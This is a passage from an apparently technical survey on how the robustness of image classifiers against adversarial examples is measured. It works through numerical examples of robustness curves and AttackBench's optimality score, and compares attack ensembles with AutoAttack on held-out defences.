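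Rounding errors are a particular problem for minimum-norm examples because they lie on the decision boundary. Two programs can run the same network on the same picture and get slightly different logits, so a perturbation that works in one may fail in the other. The 2026 competition therefore recomputed every claimed adversarial example with one fixed program. If an example missed the boundary by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still got its points, but the example couldn't invalidate another tool's proof.

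For large ImageNet classifiers, researchers usually have only the upper bounds from attacks, so they can compare attacks with one another but not with the true minimum.

### The robustness–perturbation curve

The robustness–perturbation curve plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget ε. Running a minimum-norm attack once per image is enough to estimate the whole curve, because each image stops counting as robust once ε reaches the distance the attack found for it.

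The table lists the five invented distances from the earlier example of robust accuracy, along with lower bounds and the results of two attacks. The classifier already gets the first picture wrong.

| Picture | Proven lower bound | True distance | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
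| 5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Attack A's curve starts at 80% and falls by 20 points at each of ε = 0.25, 0.30, 0.60 and 1.00. At ε = 0.55, it gives a robust accuracy of 40%, while the true value is 20% and the lower bounds guarantee 0%. The true curve is never above the attack's curve or below the curve from the lower bounds.

The area under the complete curve equals the mean distance, so a stronger attack gives a smaller area. The area is 0.43 for attack A and 0.38 for the true distances.

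### AttackBench's optimality score

AttackBench, which *Evaluating the Evaluators* summarises, uses this area to score attacks. It gives every attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes and keeps the best perturbation each attack finds, even if the attack later moves away from it. For each picture, it then takes the smallest perturbation that any attack in the pool found. The sizes of these perturbations form the reference curve.

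Let E be the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, and measure all areas from 0 to E. An attack that never succeeded would leave an area of clean accuracy × E. The score is the area that an attack removes, divided by the area that the pool's best results remove:

score = (clean accuracy × E − attack's area) / (clean accuracy × E − reference area).

With only attacks A and B in the pool, the best distances for pictures 2 to 5 are 0.25, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.95, so E is 0.95. The reference area is 0.41 and attack A's area is 0.42, so attack A scores (0.76 − 0.42) / (0.76 − 0.41), or about 0.97. Attack B scores 0.91.

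Suppose someone adds an attack that finds all the true distances. Attack A's score falls to 0.91, although its perturbations haven't changed. A score near 1 therefore means only that nothing else in the pool did much better. The distances behind the pool's curve are upper bounds on the true minima, and all the attacks could miss the same small perturbation. So the curve isn't a proven lower bound, although *Evaluating the Evaluators* calls it the "best-known lower bound on robustness".

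AttackBench tests 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD consistently did best. Scores also depended heavily on the software. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another, so a good method can score badly because of how it was implemented.

### Attack ensembles and AutoAttack

Different attacks do best on different pictures, so an ensemble that keeps the smallest perturbation for each picture can achieve a smaller average perturbation than any of its members. The usual ensemble is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence at one fixed ε. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The third is FAB, and the fourth, Square, doesn't use gradients.

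In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks for a set number of queries. Their algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average optimality score most per added query. They chose the ensembles using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 pictures per network.

AutoAttack doesn't return a smallest perturbation, so they ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines to get a curve. The table shows the results for the 13 held-out defences. Scores are percentages, and the last three columns count the defences on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack.

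| Norm | AutoAttack, mean score | Ensemble, mean score at 12,000 queries | By score, 4,000 queries | By score, 12,000 queries | At AutoAttack's usual ε, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8 | 98.9 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1 | 99.6 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2 | 99.6 | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The ensembles are clearly better than AutoAttack under the ℓ2 norm. On one ImageNet defence, AutoAttack estimated a robust accuracy of 20.3% at its usual ε, and the ensemble reduced this to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack did better on eight of the 13 defences at its usual ε, but its average lead over all 13 was only 0.2 points.

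The comparison by score somewhat favours the ensembles because the reference curve comes from the same pool of attacks. The comparison at a fixed ε avoids this problem but suits AutoAttack, which was designed for a fixed ε. AutoAttack used between 192 and 7,006 queries per picture, depending on the defence and norm, always fewer than an ensemble with 12,000. But AutoAttack needs a new run for every ε, while a single run of the ensemble covers them all.

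### Rankings that depend on the budget

Rankings of defences change with ε because their robust accuracy curves can cross. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one defence had 71.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and another had 58.9%, but the second was ahead at larger budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten defences moved at least two places in the ranking as ε varied.

Scionis and colleagues therefore rank defences by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area for an imaginary model that matches the most robust defence on each picture. This removes the need to choose ε, but the area doesn't show whether a defence does well at small budgets or large ones. The ranking also depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 defence that ranked first under ℓ∞ was in the bottom half under the other three.

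To save queries, they also suggest rejecting a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new defence's curve further. This is sensible in practice, but it doesn't prove that the new defence is less robust, because both curves come from attacks and a stronger attack might lower the established defence's curve even more. A proof would need a certified lower bound for the established defence.

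The pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so Scionis and colleagues warn that it can't fairly evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients. All the attacks might fail against such a defence for the same reason and still score close to 1.

### Targeted distances

AttackBench and the July 2026 study both count any misclassification as a success, so their scores measure how well attacks find the smallest perturbation that produces any wrong label. An attack could score 1 on every network and still greatly overestimate the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label, such as "airliner".

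The errors may be larger for distant targets, since stopping the search early inflated the norms most for the hardest targets in Zhang and Wu's tests. Carlini et al. and Tjeng et al. computed exact targeted distances, but on small MNIST networks, where each picture has nine wrong labels instead of ImageNet's 999.
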